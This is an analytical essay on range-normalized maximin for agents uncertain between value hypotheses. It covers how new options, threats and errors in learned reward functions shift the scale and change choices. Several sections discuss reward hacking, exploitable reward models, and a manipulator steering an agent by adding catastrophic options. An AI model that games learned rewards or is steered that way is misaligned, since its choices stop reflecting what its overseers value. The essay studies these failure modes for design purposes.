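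Taking the worst values from undominated policies restores the 29%, so this repair matters more for whole policies than for a single menu, and it should be part of the rule. But it can't exclude a policy that is ruinous under one hypothesis and slightly better than any other under a second. Such a policy is undominated, so it sets the bottom of the first hypothesis's scale even though it may have no chance of being chosen.

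## What happens when a more capable agent has more options

An agent that becomes more capable usually keeps its old options and gains new ones. Assume it knows what every option is worth under each hypothesis, so that new abilities bring no new doubts about value. If it chooses one option by maximin on a fixed scale, it will either switch to a new option or choose as before. With narrow normalization, a new option can also change the choice among the old ones, because it can move the ends of a hypothesis's scale. Such changes may come quickly, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public AI models are rapidly becoming more capable at work relevant to AI research and development.

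Many new abilities don't change the scale. Peitler and Schlag call an alternative "comparable" to a menu if each person finds it exactly as good as some lottery over that menu. An option worth 8 under H1 and 800 under H2 is comparable to a, b, c and e. It changes none of their scores, and the agent picks it because it scores 0.8 under both hypotheses. Problems arise when a new option is better or worse under some hypothesis than everything the agent could do before, because that changes the scale.

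### How an old score changes

Let R be a hypothesis's range on the old menu, and let u be an old option's normalized score. New options raise the best value under this hypothesis by D and lower the worst by d. The old option lies uR above the old worst value, so it lies uR + d above the new one. The range is now R + d + D, and the new score is

u′ = (uR + d) / (R + d + D).

If new options raise only the best value under one hypothesis, every old score above 0 under that hypothesis falls. Maximin ranks options by their lowest score, and this hypothesis now determines that score for more of the old options. Any change in the choice among the old options is therefore to one that ranks higher under this hypothesis. If new options lower only the worst value, every old score below 1 rises and the hypothesis determines fewer of the lowest scores, so the choice among the old options can only move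 to one that ranks lower under it.

When both ends move, the old scores are squeezed toward d/(d + D). Scores above that fraction fall and scores below it rise.

The limits are clearest with two hypotheses, no lotteries, and a change only in H1's range. As D grows without bound and d stays at 0, the old options' H1 scores approach 0. The agent then picks the old option that is best under H1 among those that score above 0 under H2. As d grows without bound and D stays at 0, the old options' H1 scores approach 1, and the agent picks the old option that is best under H2.

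If d and D grow in a fixed proportion, the old options' H1 scores all approach d/(d + D), and H1's influence on the choice depends on that fraction. The agent picks the option that is best under H1 from among the old options whose H2 scores are above the fraction. On the four-option menu, it picks b if the fraction is below 0.45, c if it is between 0.45 and 0.7, and e if it is above 0.7, even though the values of b, c and e stay the same.

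### New options that the agent doesn't choose

Much smaller changes are enough to alter the choice. Let f be a new option worth 40 under H1 and 0 under H2, written (40, 0), and let g be another worth (−40, 0). Neither changes H2's range, and both score 0 under H2, so the agent picks neither unless it can use lotteries.

| Option | H2 score | H1 score, original menu | H1 score with f | H1 score with g | H1 score with f and g |
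|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.625 |
| b | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.175 | 0.94 | 0.5875 |
| c | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.5625 |
| e | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Choice | | **c** | **b** | **e** | **c** |

Adding f moves the choice from c to b. Adding g instead of f moves it from c to e, which is the worst of the old options under H1. When the agent has both f and g, it chooses c again. The switch to b happens once f is worth more than about 11.1 under H1, and the switch to e once g is worth less than about −23.3.

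The switch to b is hard to defend as a trade. Moving from c to b always loses 25% of the range under H2. On the original menu, the agent declines this move even though it gains 20% of the range under H1. With f available, the agent accepts it for a gain of only 5% of H1's range, because c's H1 score has dropped to 0.125 and maximin gives absolute priority to the lowest score. Moving to b hardly reduces the loss under H1, nearly all of which comes from refusing f. This weakens the possible defense that the loss has become more pressing because c now achieves only an eighth of what is possible if H1 is true.

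With g available, the move from c to e looks like a small loss for a different reason. It gives up 5 units under H1, which were half of the range before and are now a tenth. The loss looks small only because the range now includes a disaster that the agent was never going to cause.

An agent that adds normalized scores responds differently to f than one that uses maximin. Widening H1's range in either direction shrinks the normalized differences among the old options under H1, so both f and g make e the best of the old options for an agent that adds scores. Under maximin, a higher best value under H1 instead increases H1's influence over the ranking of the old options.

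The order in which an agent gains its abilities also matters. If it gains f first and g later, it chooses c, then b, then c again. Designers who observe a weaker version of the agent may therefore learn little about how a stronger version will choose among the same options, even if its hypotheses and decision rule stay the same.

### When a coin toss replaces a compromise

If the agent can use lotteries, it may use f after all. On the original menu, the best lottery mixed b and c. With f available, the best lottery is a fair coin toss between f and e, which scores 0.5 under both hypotheses. The coin toss is worth 20 under H1 and 500 under H2, while the mix of b and c was worth 5.89 and 589.

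The two scores of any mixture of f and e add up to 1. An option can improve on these mixtures only if its two scores add up to more than 1. On the original menu, the sum was 1.15 for b and 1.2 for c. Adding f reduces these sums to 0.625 and 0.825.

The change is gradual if f's value under H1 rises slowly from 10. Option b drops out of the best lottery when that value reaches 10.6, leaving a mixture of c and f. Option c drops out at about 16.7, and from then on the agent tosses a coin between the two extremes.

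The agent would give up the compromise even without range normalization. A lottery that gives f a probability of 12.5% and e 87.5% is worth 5 under H1 and 875 under H2, so it dominates c. A similar lottery dominates b. Any agent that values lotteries by their expected utility and avoids dominated ones must therefore choose f, e or a mixture of them. The scale determines only the proportions. If the agent kept its original scale, on which f scores 4 under H1, the best lottery would give f a probability of 20% rather than 50%.

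Still, the agent's actual results become much more extreme. Before, the draw produced b or c, each of which scores at least 0.45 under both hypotheses. Now it produces f or e, each of which is the worst available option under one of the hypotheses. If H2 is true, the agent has an even chance of achieving nothing of value.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a defence of such lotteries. If many agents face the same choice and each tosses its own coin, the group will almost certainly split its efforts. They prefer to settle what to do under moral uncertainty first and then ask which procedures work well in practice. The defence would in any case fail if all the agents acted on a single toss.

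Greater power doesn't always have this effect. Suppose the agent gains h, worth (30, 900), along with f. Option h scores 0.75 under H1 and 0.9 under H2, so the agent chooses it if lotteries aren't allowed. If they are, the agent picks h with a probability of about 87% and f with 13%, for an expected value of 31.3 under H1 and 783 under H2, both higher than on the original menu. The scores and the choice also stay the same if new technology multiplies the value of every option by 4 under H1 and by 10 under H2, because each range grows by the same factor as the values within it.

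The effect of new abilities depends on whether they improve the extremes more than the compromises. In a simple model, this depends on the returns to resources. The agent divides r units of resources between two goals, one for each hypothesis, and putting all r units into one goal gives a score of 1 under that goal's hypothesis.

- If value is proportional to spending, an even split scores 0.5 under both hypotheses, the same as a coin toss, however large r is.
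- If value is the square root of spending, an even split scores about 0.71 for every r.
- If value levels off, following 1 − e^(−r) when the agent spends r units on a goal, an even split scores 1/(1 + e^(−r/2)). This is 0.73 for 2 units and 0.99 for 10.
- If value is the square of spending, an even split scores only 0.25, and the agent does better to toss a coin.

Growing power therefore favours compromise when the agent can nearly satisfy both goals. It favours randomizing when it opens up projects, such as option f, that are enormously valuable under one hypothesis but require all of the agent's resources.

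### What monotonicity promises

Monotonicity is the axiom that distinguishes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from Nash's. With two hypotheses and lotteries, it guarantees that new options do no harm only if they leave both hypotheses' best and worst values unchanged, as adding (8, 800) does.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's original, stronger version protects one party's result when the set grows without changing the other party's best outcome. Adding f doesn't change the best value under H2, so the result under H1 is protected, and it rises from 5.89 to 20. But f raises the best value under H1, so the result under H2 is not protected, and it falls from 589 to 500.

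Neither version applies when g is added, because both assume a fixed disagreement point. Narrow normalization sets this point at the worst values on the menu, so adding g moves it from (0, 0) to (−40, 0). The best lottery then becomes an even mixture of c and e, worth 2.5 under H1 and 850 under H2. Its value under H1 has fallen by more than half, although adding g neither improves nor removes any outcome.

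In an actual negotiation, g would have no such effect, because a terrible agreement that nobody would sign doesn't change what happens if the talks fail. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* expresses this as an axiom, under which a solution may depend only on outcomes that give each party at least its disagreement utility.

The direction of g's effect follows from a result Thomson proved in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987), which concerns moving the disagreement point while the feasible outcomes stay the same. Bossert (1994), in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, explains that a higher disagreement utility strengthens a party's bargaining position, and that under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions it never leaves that party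 worse off. Lowering the worst value under H1 can therefore never improve the result under H1.

Bossert adds that with three or more parties, a change in one party's disagreement utility can affect the others in unexpected ways. If y in Roth's menu of x, y and z is worth 0.8 under H3 instead of 1, the best lottery is an even toss between x and y, which scores 0.5 under H1, 0.5 under H2 and 0.9 under H3. If the menu then gains an option worth −4 under H1 and 0 under H2 and H3, the agent chooses x with a probability of only 1/6, and the value under H3 falls to 0.83, although the new option changed only H1's range. So a hypothesis can lose influence merely because it agrees with one whose worst case has become worse.

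With two parties, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give each party at least the midpoint between its disagreement utility and its best outcome. With f, the H2 value therefore can't fall below 500, however valuable f is under H1. But adding g lowers the midpoint for H1 to −15, which is worse than every original option, so the guarantee no longer rules any of them out. As g gets worse, the best lottery approaches choosing e with certainty, and the H1 value approaches 0, the old minimum.

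### The loss of an absolute guarantee

On a fixed scale, new options can never lower the minimum score that maximin secures, because the old choice is still available and its lowest score is unchanged. This argument fails on a menu scale, because new options can change the range and therefore the old choice's score. The agent then secures a share of a range that depends on the options, and even if that share stays the same or rises, it may be worth less in a hypothesis's own units.

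If we keep the original scale, adding f improves the outcome under both hypotheses. The best lottery, 20% f and 80% e, is worth 8 under H1 and 800 under H2, and the guaranteed score rises from 0.589 to 0.8. Rescaling to the new menu instead reduces the H2 value to 500.

Even on a fixed scale, a new option can lower the score under one hypothesis. Without lotteries, the agent would switch from c, which scores 0.5 under H1 and 0.7 under H2, to a new option that scored 0.55 under both. The H2 score would fall to 0.55, but no new option could bring it below 0.5, because c already guarantees that much under both hypotheses.

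On a menu scale without lotteries, there is no such floor. If we add an option worth (9.9, 1) to the original four, the agent still picks c, because the new option is almost worthless under H2. If f then becomes worth 10,000 under H1, the lower score is 0.0007 for b, 0.0005 for c and 0.00099 for the new option, so the agent picks the new option. The H2 value of the agent's choice has fallen from 700 to 1, although the agent doesn't use f.

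The fixed scale has the opposite fault of giving too little weight to new opportunities. If f is worth 40,000 under H1, the best lottery on the original scale gives it a probability of only 0.025%. That lottery is worth just under 10 under H1, about the old maximum, while a coin toss would be worth 20,000. An agent using this scale treats the old maximum under H1 as nearly all it needs to achieve. Someone who chose maximin to protect against bad results will probably still prefer the fixed scale, while someone who wants the agent to achieve a fair share of what is possible under each hypothesis will prefer to rescale.

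An agent can avoid part of the loss by planning ahead. For example, an agent might choose from the original menu today and from the same menu plus f tomorrow, with values that add up over the two days. If it applies range-normalized maximin separately each day, the total is worth 25.9 under H1 and 1,089 under H2. If it knows that f is coming and applies the rule once to plans for both days, it chooses e today and f with probability 77% tomorrow, because gaining value under H1 means giving up less value under H2 tomorrow than today. That plan is better under both hypotheses, worth 30.8 under H1 and 1,231 under H2.

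The drawback is that today's choice depends on a forecast of the agent's own abilities. If f never becomes available, the agent will have chosen the worst option under H1 for an exchange it can't complete. The agent also can't plan for abilities that nobody foresaw.

### An opening for extortion

In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong was wary of counting the worst outcome because doing so seems to open a utility function up to extortion. He doesn't explain how, but g shows one way it could happen under maximin.

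Someone who wants the agent to choose e rather than c can give it the power to do something terrible under H1, such as a button that would bring about g. The agent never presses the button, but having that option stretches H1's scale downward, and the agent switches to e. An ordinary extortionist would threaten to do something terrible under H1 unless the agent complied, but this manipulator doesn't have to make a threat, let alone carry one out.

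A threat can work in the same way if it attaches a terrible result to one of the agent's policies. When someone threatens disaster if the agent refuses, refusing becomes the new worst policy under H1. Even if the agent avoids that policy, H1 now has less influence on the agent's other decisions.

Armstrong notes in a reply to a commenter that the minimum is the lowest expected utility of any policy, not the worst possible outcome. This weakens idle threats, but only in proportion to how unlikely they are. A 1% chance of an outcome worth −4,000 under H1, with 0 otherwise, lowers the minimum to −40, as g does. If utility under a hypothesis has no lower bound, a threatener can make up for low credibility by naming a worse disaster.

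This also happens without a manipulator. The commenter observed that min–max scaling gives overwhelming weight to theories on which nothing very bad can happen. That remark was about sums, but g has a similar effect on maximin. As an agent becomes able to cause catastrophes, the hypotheses that rate them as catastrophic lose influence over its ordinary choices, while hypotheses that are indifferent to them lose none. The hypotheses that lose influence still keep the agent from causing a catastrophe, but the designers of a powerful agent would presumably want them to have more influence in general as the dangers grew.

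### How the proposed repairs respond

We can test the repairs from the earlier debates on the same menu. Besides f and g, we add an option j, worth (−40, 1001), which is as bad as g under H1 but slightly better than e under H2. Lotteries are not available. Every rule in the table picks c from the original four options. "Original scale" means the ranges of those four options, kept fixed when options are added.

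| Rule | Choice with f | Choice with g | Choice with j |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin, range of the whole menu | b | e | e |
| Maximin, range of the undominated options | b | c | e |
| Maximin, z-scores | b | c | e |
| Maximin, mean–max | b | c | e |
| Maximin, random-dictator zero with equal credences | b | c | e |
| Maximin, original scale | c | c | c |
| Smallest maximum shortfall, original scale | f | c | c |
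| Nash product, disagreement point held at (0, 0) | c | c | c |

Scaling to the undominated options removes g's influence, since all the original options dominate g. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) also normalizes over the Pareto frontier, and credits Kenneth Arrow with observing in 1951 that scaling over all alternatives makes the result depend on dominated ones. But j is undominated, because it is the best option under H2. It stretches H1's scale as g did, and e wins with a lower score of 0.8. A manipulator can therefore get around this repair by adding a tiny benefit under H2 to the harm under H1. The repair has no effect on f, which is also undominated.

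With either z-scores or mean–max scaling, the agent still chooses c after gaining g, because the mean falls by only a fifth as much as g's value does. With z-scores, c's lowest score is 0.47 and e's is 0.19. Under this method the agent chooses c however bad g becomes, because the standard deviation grows along with the original options' distance from the mean, so none of their H1 scores can rise much above 0.5. With mean–max scaling, the agent switches to e once g is worth less than about −67. Adding j changes the choice under both methods, although with z-scores e beats c by only 0.195 to 0.185.

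Under both scales, the agent switches to b when it gains f. Adding f raises the H1 mean above the value of every original option, so those options all score below 0 under H1, and the agent picks b to keep its worst score as high as possible. The random-dictator zero gives the same pattern. Adding g doesn't affect the zero because no hypothesis would pick g, but adding f or j does, because f becomes H1's favourite and j becomes H2's.

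Comparing shortfalls on the original scale makes the worst values irrelevant, because the agent measures down from the best option, but it also makes the agent react strongly to f. Every original option now falls at least 3 original ranges short under H1, while f falls only 1 short under H2, so the agent chooses f outright. If it can use lotteries, it gives f a probability of 80%, compared with 50% on the menu scale and 20% under maximin on the original scale. This is the natural result if f means that H1 has four times as much at stake as before and H2 has no more than before, but it doesn't protect anyone who was relying on a minimum under H2.

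Maximizing the Nash product still selects c because gains are measured from a fixed disagreement point. The product is 3,150 for b and 3,500 for c, and adding f, which has a product of 0, doesn't change either. Under Nash's independence axiom, which Kıbrıs calls contraction independence, a new option changes the choice only if the agent chooses that option or, with lotteries, a mixture that includes it. Options g and j are excluded because they are worse than the disagreement point under H1.

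This stability depends on keeping the disagreement point fixed. If the agent instead measures gains from the worst values on the current menu, adding g raises the product to 31,500 for c and 40,000 for e, so the Nash rule switches to e as well. Keeping the point at (0, 0) requires a reason to use the worst values from one particular menu rather than those from any later one. A default such as doing nothing could provide a fixed point, but this would favour the default.

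The Nash product does not preserve the compromise either when lotteries are available. When f is feasible, it selects a 50/50 lottery between f and e, the same one range-normalized maximin selects, and the value under H2 again falls to 500.

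## Using the rule with learned reward functions

An agent rarely knows exactly what every option is worth. If its value hypotheses are reward functions fitted to data, such as people's choices between pairs of responses, the agent has to search for the best and worst values under each function, and it can get them wrong.

### Finding the best and worst policies

With n reward functions, range normalization over policies takes four steps.

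1. For each reward function, train a policy to maximize it, and record that policy's average reward as the best value.
2. For each reward function, train another policy to minimize it, and record the average as the worst value.
3. Rescale each reward function with these two numbers.
4. Train one more policy to make its lowest normalized score as high as possible.

When there are only a few options, the last step is the linear program from before, but nobody can list all the policies a language model could follow. The usual substitute is a game with two alternating moves. One shifts weight toward whichever reward function has the lowest score, and the other trains the policy on the weighted sum of the reward functions.

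The procedure needs 2n + 1 training runs for n reward functions. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) report in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that training one policy for harmlessness and another for helpfulness took 18.53 hours on an A100 graphics processor, using a language model with seven billion parameters. At that rate, the five runs for two reward functions would take about 46 hours. Training a separate policy for each of eleven weightings of the two rewards took 101.94 hours. *The Kalai-Smorodinski solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* recommends that solution partly because it leads to a single compromise without mapping the whole Pareto frontier.

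Step 2 is awkward because engineers would have to build a policy that is as harmful as the reward model can recognize. With two reward functions, they can skip this step by scaling over the undominated policies, which only requires scoring the policies from step 1 under both functions. With three or more, they still have to search the frontier for the worst values. A rule that compares shortfalls, which *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) calls regret, also needs only the best values, provided the unit is set some other way.

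### When the menu is a sample

Many systems avoid this training by drawing K responses from a language model and picking one of them. The K responses are then the feasible options, and finding the best and worst takes almost no computation. But the scale now depends on which responses the model happens to produce.

Suppose the agent draws three of the four options a, b, c and e. If it draws a, b and c, then b scores 0.4 under H1 and 0.64 under H2, while c scores 0 and 1, so maximin picks b. If it draws b, c and e, then b scores 1 and 0, while c scores 0.71 and 0.45, so maximin picks c. Both b and c are available in each draw.

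The scale can keep changing as the sample grows. Suppose that the values of responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under H1, but follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 under H2, so that a few are very high. The average H2 range is 3 times the average H1 range in samples of 2, 3.8 times in samples of 16 and 7.5 times in samples of 1,000. A given difference under H2 therefore counts for less as the agent draws more responses.

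The scale can also drift during training. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) rescales each objective by the lowest and highest returns seen so far. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) uses the highest reward so far as the top of the scale. It notes that training may become unstable when the agent finds a new high, but reports that the agent eventually learns the best behaviour. In both cases the reference set grows as the search improves, even if the agent's real options stay the same.

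### Which way the errors push

Suppose a hypothesis has a true range R, and the agent puts its best value too high by δ and its worst value too low by ε, but values the other options correctly. The errors act on the scale just as real new options would. An option whose true score is u gets a score that is off by

((1 − u)ε − uδ) / (R + δ + ε).

A hypothesis gains influence if its best value is overestimated and loses influence if its worst value is underestimated. On the four-option menu without lotteries, the choice changes once H1's best value is overestimated by about 11% of its range, or its worst value is underestimated by about 233% of its range.

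A weak search causes the opposite errors. If training fails to find the best policy under a hypothesis, the recorded best value is too low and the hypothesis loses influence. Goals that are hard to train for would therefore count for less than equally plausible goals that are easy to train for.

The same estimation error matters more when the range is small. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, prove this for a closely related rule, which measures each group's gain from a default predictor instead of from the worst option. Their bound on the loss in the lowest score is proportional to the estimation error divided by the smallest range, and it holds only if the error is below a quarter of that range. H3 valued e 0.001 above the other options, so the estimates would have to be accurate to within 0.00025 for the bound to hold.

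An option that the learned reward overrates is worse than a misjudged endpoint, because the agent may choose it. Suppose the learned version of H1 gives a new option x a value of 40, although x is really worth 0 under both hypotheses. The agent can't distinguish x from f, the option that really was worth 40 under H1. Without lotteries, it picks b, which is truly better under H1 than c, so the error happens to improve the result under H1. With lotteries, which a language model uses whenever it samples its responses, the agent tosses a coin between x and e, expecting 20 under H1 and 500 under H2. The error gives H1 more influence over the choice, but all of that influence goes toward choosing x. Since x and e are both worth 0 under H1, the real result is 0 under H1 and 500 under H2, compared with 5.89 and 589 for the original lottery between b and c.

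An error at the bottom of the range is harder to notice. If the learned version of H1 rates some harmless option at −40, the agent never chooses that option, so nobody sees that the rating was wrong.

### Why the extremes are the least reliable part

Picking the highest of many estimates favours those that are too high. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies models that control robots, makes this point about choosing the top-scoring candidate from a growing sample. If all the options are equally good and the errors are normally distributed, the highest of 16 estimates is on average 1.8 standard deviations too high, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.2 too high. The lowest estimates are too low by the same amounts. If a hypothesis assigns the same value to 1,000 options, the estimates of that value would therefore have a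 range of about 6.5 standard deviations, and range normalization would stretch this noise over the whole scale from 0 to 1.

The best and worst policies are also the ones that optimization has pushed furthest from the training data, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model's accuracy on that data does not guarantee accuracy elsewhere. The reward estimate for the worst policy may be even less reliable than the estimate for the best, since ordinary training data probably contain few responses that someone made as bad as possible.

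*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when a larger sample starts to do harm. In its example, correct answers have a higher average reward than wrong ones, but the rewards of wrong answers vary more. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at a sample size of roughly

exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

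This happens at about 7 samples if the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, and at about 3,000 if the standard deviations differ by 0.25 instead. Training a policy to find an endpoint searches much more thoroughly than drawing a few samples, so it is more likely to pass this point.

An error in a learned reward function can make its recorded best value too high or too low. In the better-known case, a bad output scores above the truly best one, which pushes the recorded value up. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes another case, in which a bad output scores above the starting policy but below the truly best output. Training can then stall near the bad output, and engineers who stop the run there will record a best value that is too low. Exploitable reward functions therefore tend to gain influence when the search is strong, but may lose it when the search gets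 stuck.

One could take the best and worst values only over policies within a fixed distance of a reference model, which would keep both endpoints nearer to the data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links weaker penalties for straying from the reference model to more reward hacking. The drawback is that the scale would ignore whatever the reference model rarely does, including behavior that is actually valuable.

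*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes pessimism about uncertain rewards when choosing among sampled responses. Lowering an uncertain estimate is cautious when the agent is deciding whether to pick that response. Under range normalization, however, lowering the estimate at the top of a hypothesis's scale also reduces that hypothesis's influence, which is cautious only if its high values were false.

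The hypotheses may also be learned from different amounts of data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) tries to reduce the estimation errors of an earlier maximin method for groups of users by learning what the groups' preferences have in common. This should help groups with little data, but a mistake in the shared part would affect every group.

### What the experiments test

Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, apply the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula to the rewards of several stakeholders. The rewards already lie between 0 and 1, and the disagreement and ideal points are parameters of the method. With these points set to 0 and 1, the formula is maximin on the given rewards. It becomes narrow normalization only if the points are each stakeholder's worst and best rewards among the available actions.

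In the loan experiment, a bank, an applicant and a regulator have rewards for three actions: granting the loan, granting a smaller one or refusing. In the health experiment, the only actions are to treat an infant or not, so a narrow scale would keep only each stakeholder's ranking. The rewards come from rules of thumb with added noise, not from real stakeholders. Methods that pursued a single goal tended to be more accurate, while compromises did better on measures such as equal treatment of demographic groups. These results are evidence for considering several stakeholders, but they provide little evidence for choosing one scale over another.

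The framework also uses narrow normalization to select a decision rule. Vineis and colleagues rescale each performance measure by the scores of the best and worst rules in the comparison, then add up the results. Including one very bad rule can therefore change which of the others ranks first.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, solve a max–min game while a language model writes. The model proposes up to 16 continuations of a response, and the algorithm finds the weights on the objectives that are least favourable to it. It then picks the continuation with the highest weighted value. None of their three tests uses range normalization:

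- For helpfulness and harmlessness, they apparently use the scores of two reward models as they are.
- For five objectives that include safety and honesty, they standardize the scores with the mean and standard deviation from the training data.
- For up to ten values, such as autonomy and compassion, the reward is the probability that a response supports the value.

In the first test, GPT-4o scored each response on both objectives, and a response won if its lower score was higher than that of the unmodified model's response. The method won 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.6% for equal weights, and added less than 4.5% to the time per token.

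Son and colleagues also increased the number of candidates from 2 to 16, which raised the average worst-case reward from 0.68 to 1.27, as measured by the reward models themselves. Results were less favourable when GPT-4o judged a simpler method, which picks the whole response whose lowest reward is highest. That method's win rate was 53.5% with 2 candidates, 54.2% with 8 and 52.6% with 16. Son and colleagues attribute the drop to over-optimization of the harmlessness reward. That is plausible, but with 1,024 prompts a drop of 1.6 points could easily be chance.

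Lee and colleagues come closer to testing the scale itself. Their algorithm looks for the weightings of objectives on which the current policy does worst and trains on those. To find them, it scores each response roughly by how many others in its batch it beats. Replacing this score with range normalization changed the results little, but required knowing the range of each reward in advance. With ranks, one wildly overrated response can't stretch the scale. However, the algorithm trained the policy on the raw rewards, so the experiment shows only that the scale made little difference to the choice of which weightings to train on.

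They also rescored the responses with new reward models. A rival method that needs to know each reward's range beforehand had done well under the original models but did far worse under the new ones. This is consistent with the worry that the extremes are unreliable, although the rival method differs in other ways too.

Murillo-González and colleagues ran robot experiments with an objective very close to the agent's rule. With equal weights and no smoothing, the objective is exactly maximin on range-normalized returns. A ground robot searched an area while limiting its exposure, and the method found compromises that no weighted sum of the objectives can reach. This helps an agent that must commit to one policy, but not one that can use lotteries over policies, because mixtures of the policies that weighted sums can reach are at least as good.

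Han and colleagues provide the clearest numbers on what equal shares do. They predicted the incomes of two groups of workers with a single model in 400 settings, which covered 50 US states, two ways of dividing the workers and four predictive features. The possible improvement over the default differed between the groups by more than a factor of two in 26% of the settings. In North Dakota, age was about ten times as useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers as those of white workers. Counting the possible improvement as 1 unit for white workers and 10 for non-white workers gives these results:

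| Rule | Gain for white workers | Gain for non-white workers |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest maximum shortfall | −0.74 (−74%) | 8.2 (82%) |
| Equal shares | 0.57 (57%) | 5.7 (57%) |

Han and colleagues present the first row as a failure because white workers end up worse off than under the default. But moving to equal shares improves one group's result by 1.31 units and worsens the other's by 2.5. Prediction errors for the two groups are in the same units, so these changes can be compared, and equal shares aren't obviously better. Value hypotheses have no common unit, which makes equal shares easier to defend for them.

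None of these experiments adds an option that widens one hypothesis's scale and then checks whether the choice among the old options changes. Son and colleagues vary the number of candidates, but their scales don't depend on the candidates. In the robot experiments the scale changes, but only as a by-product of training.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, designed their method for heart allocation, where the feasible policies may change with the patients, the supply of donors and clinical practice. They therefore asked each person to make about 40 comparisons between hypothetical outcomes, and fixed the scale of each person's utility function without reference to the feasible policies. Judged by the combined utility function, their optimized policy achieved 95% of what was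 possible with hindsight, against 66% for the current US policy. They maximized overall welfare, so the result is not evidence about maximin.

A direct test would be easy with sampled responses. Engineers could apply range-normalized maximin to the same 16 candidates twice, the second time with one extra response written to exploit the harmlessness reward, and count how often the choice among the original 16 changes.
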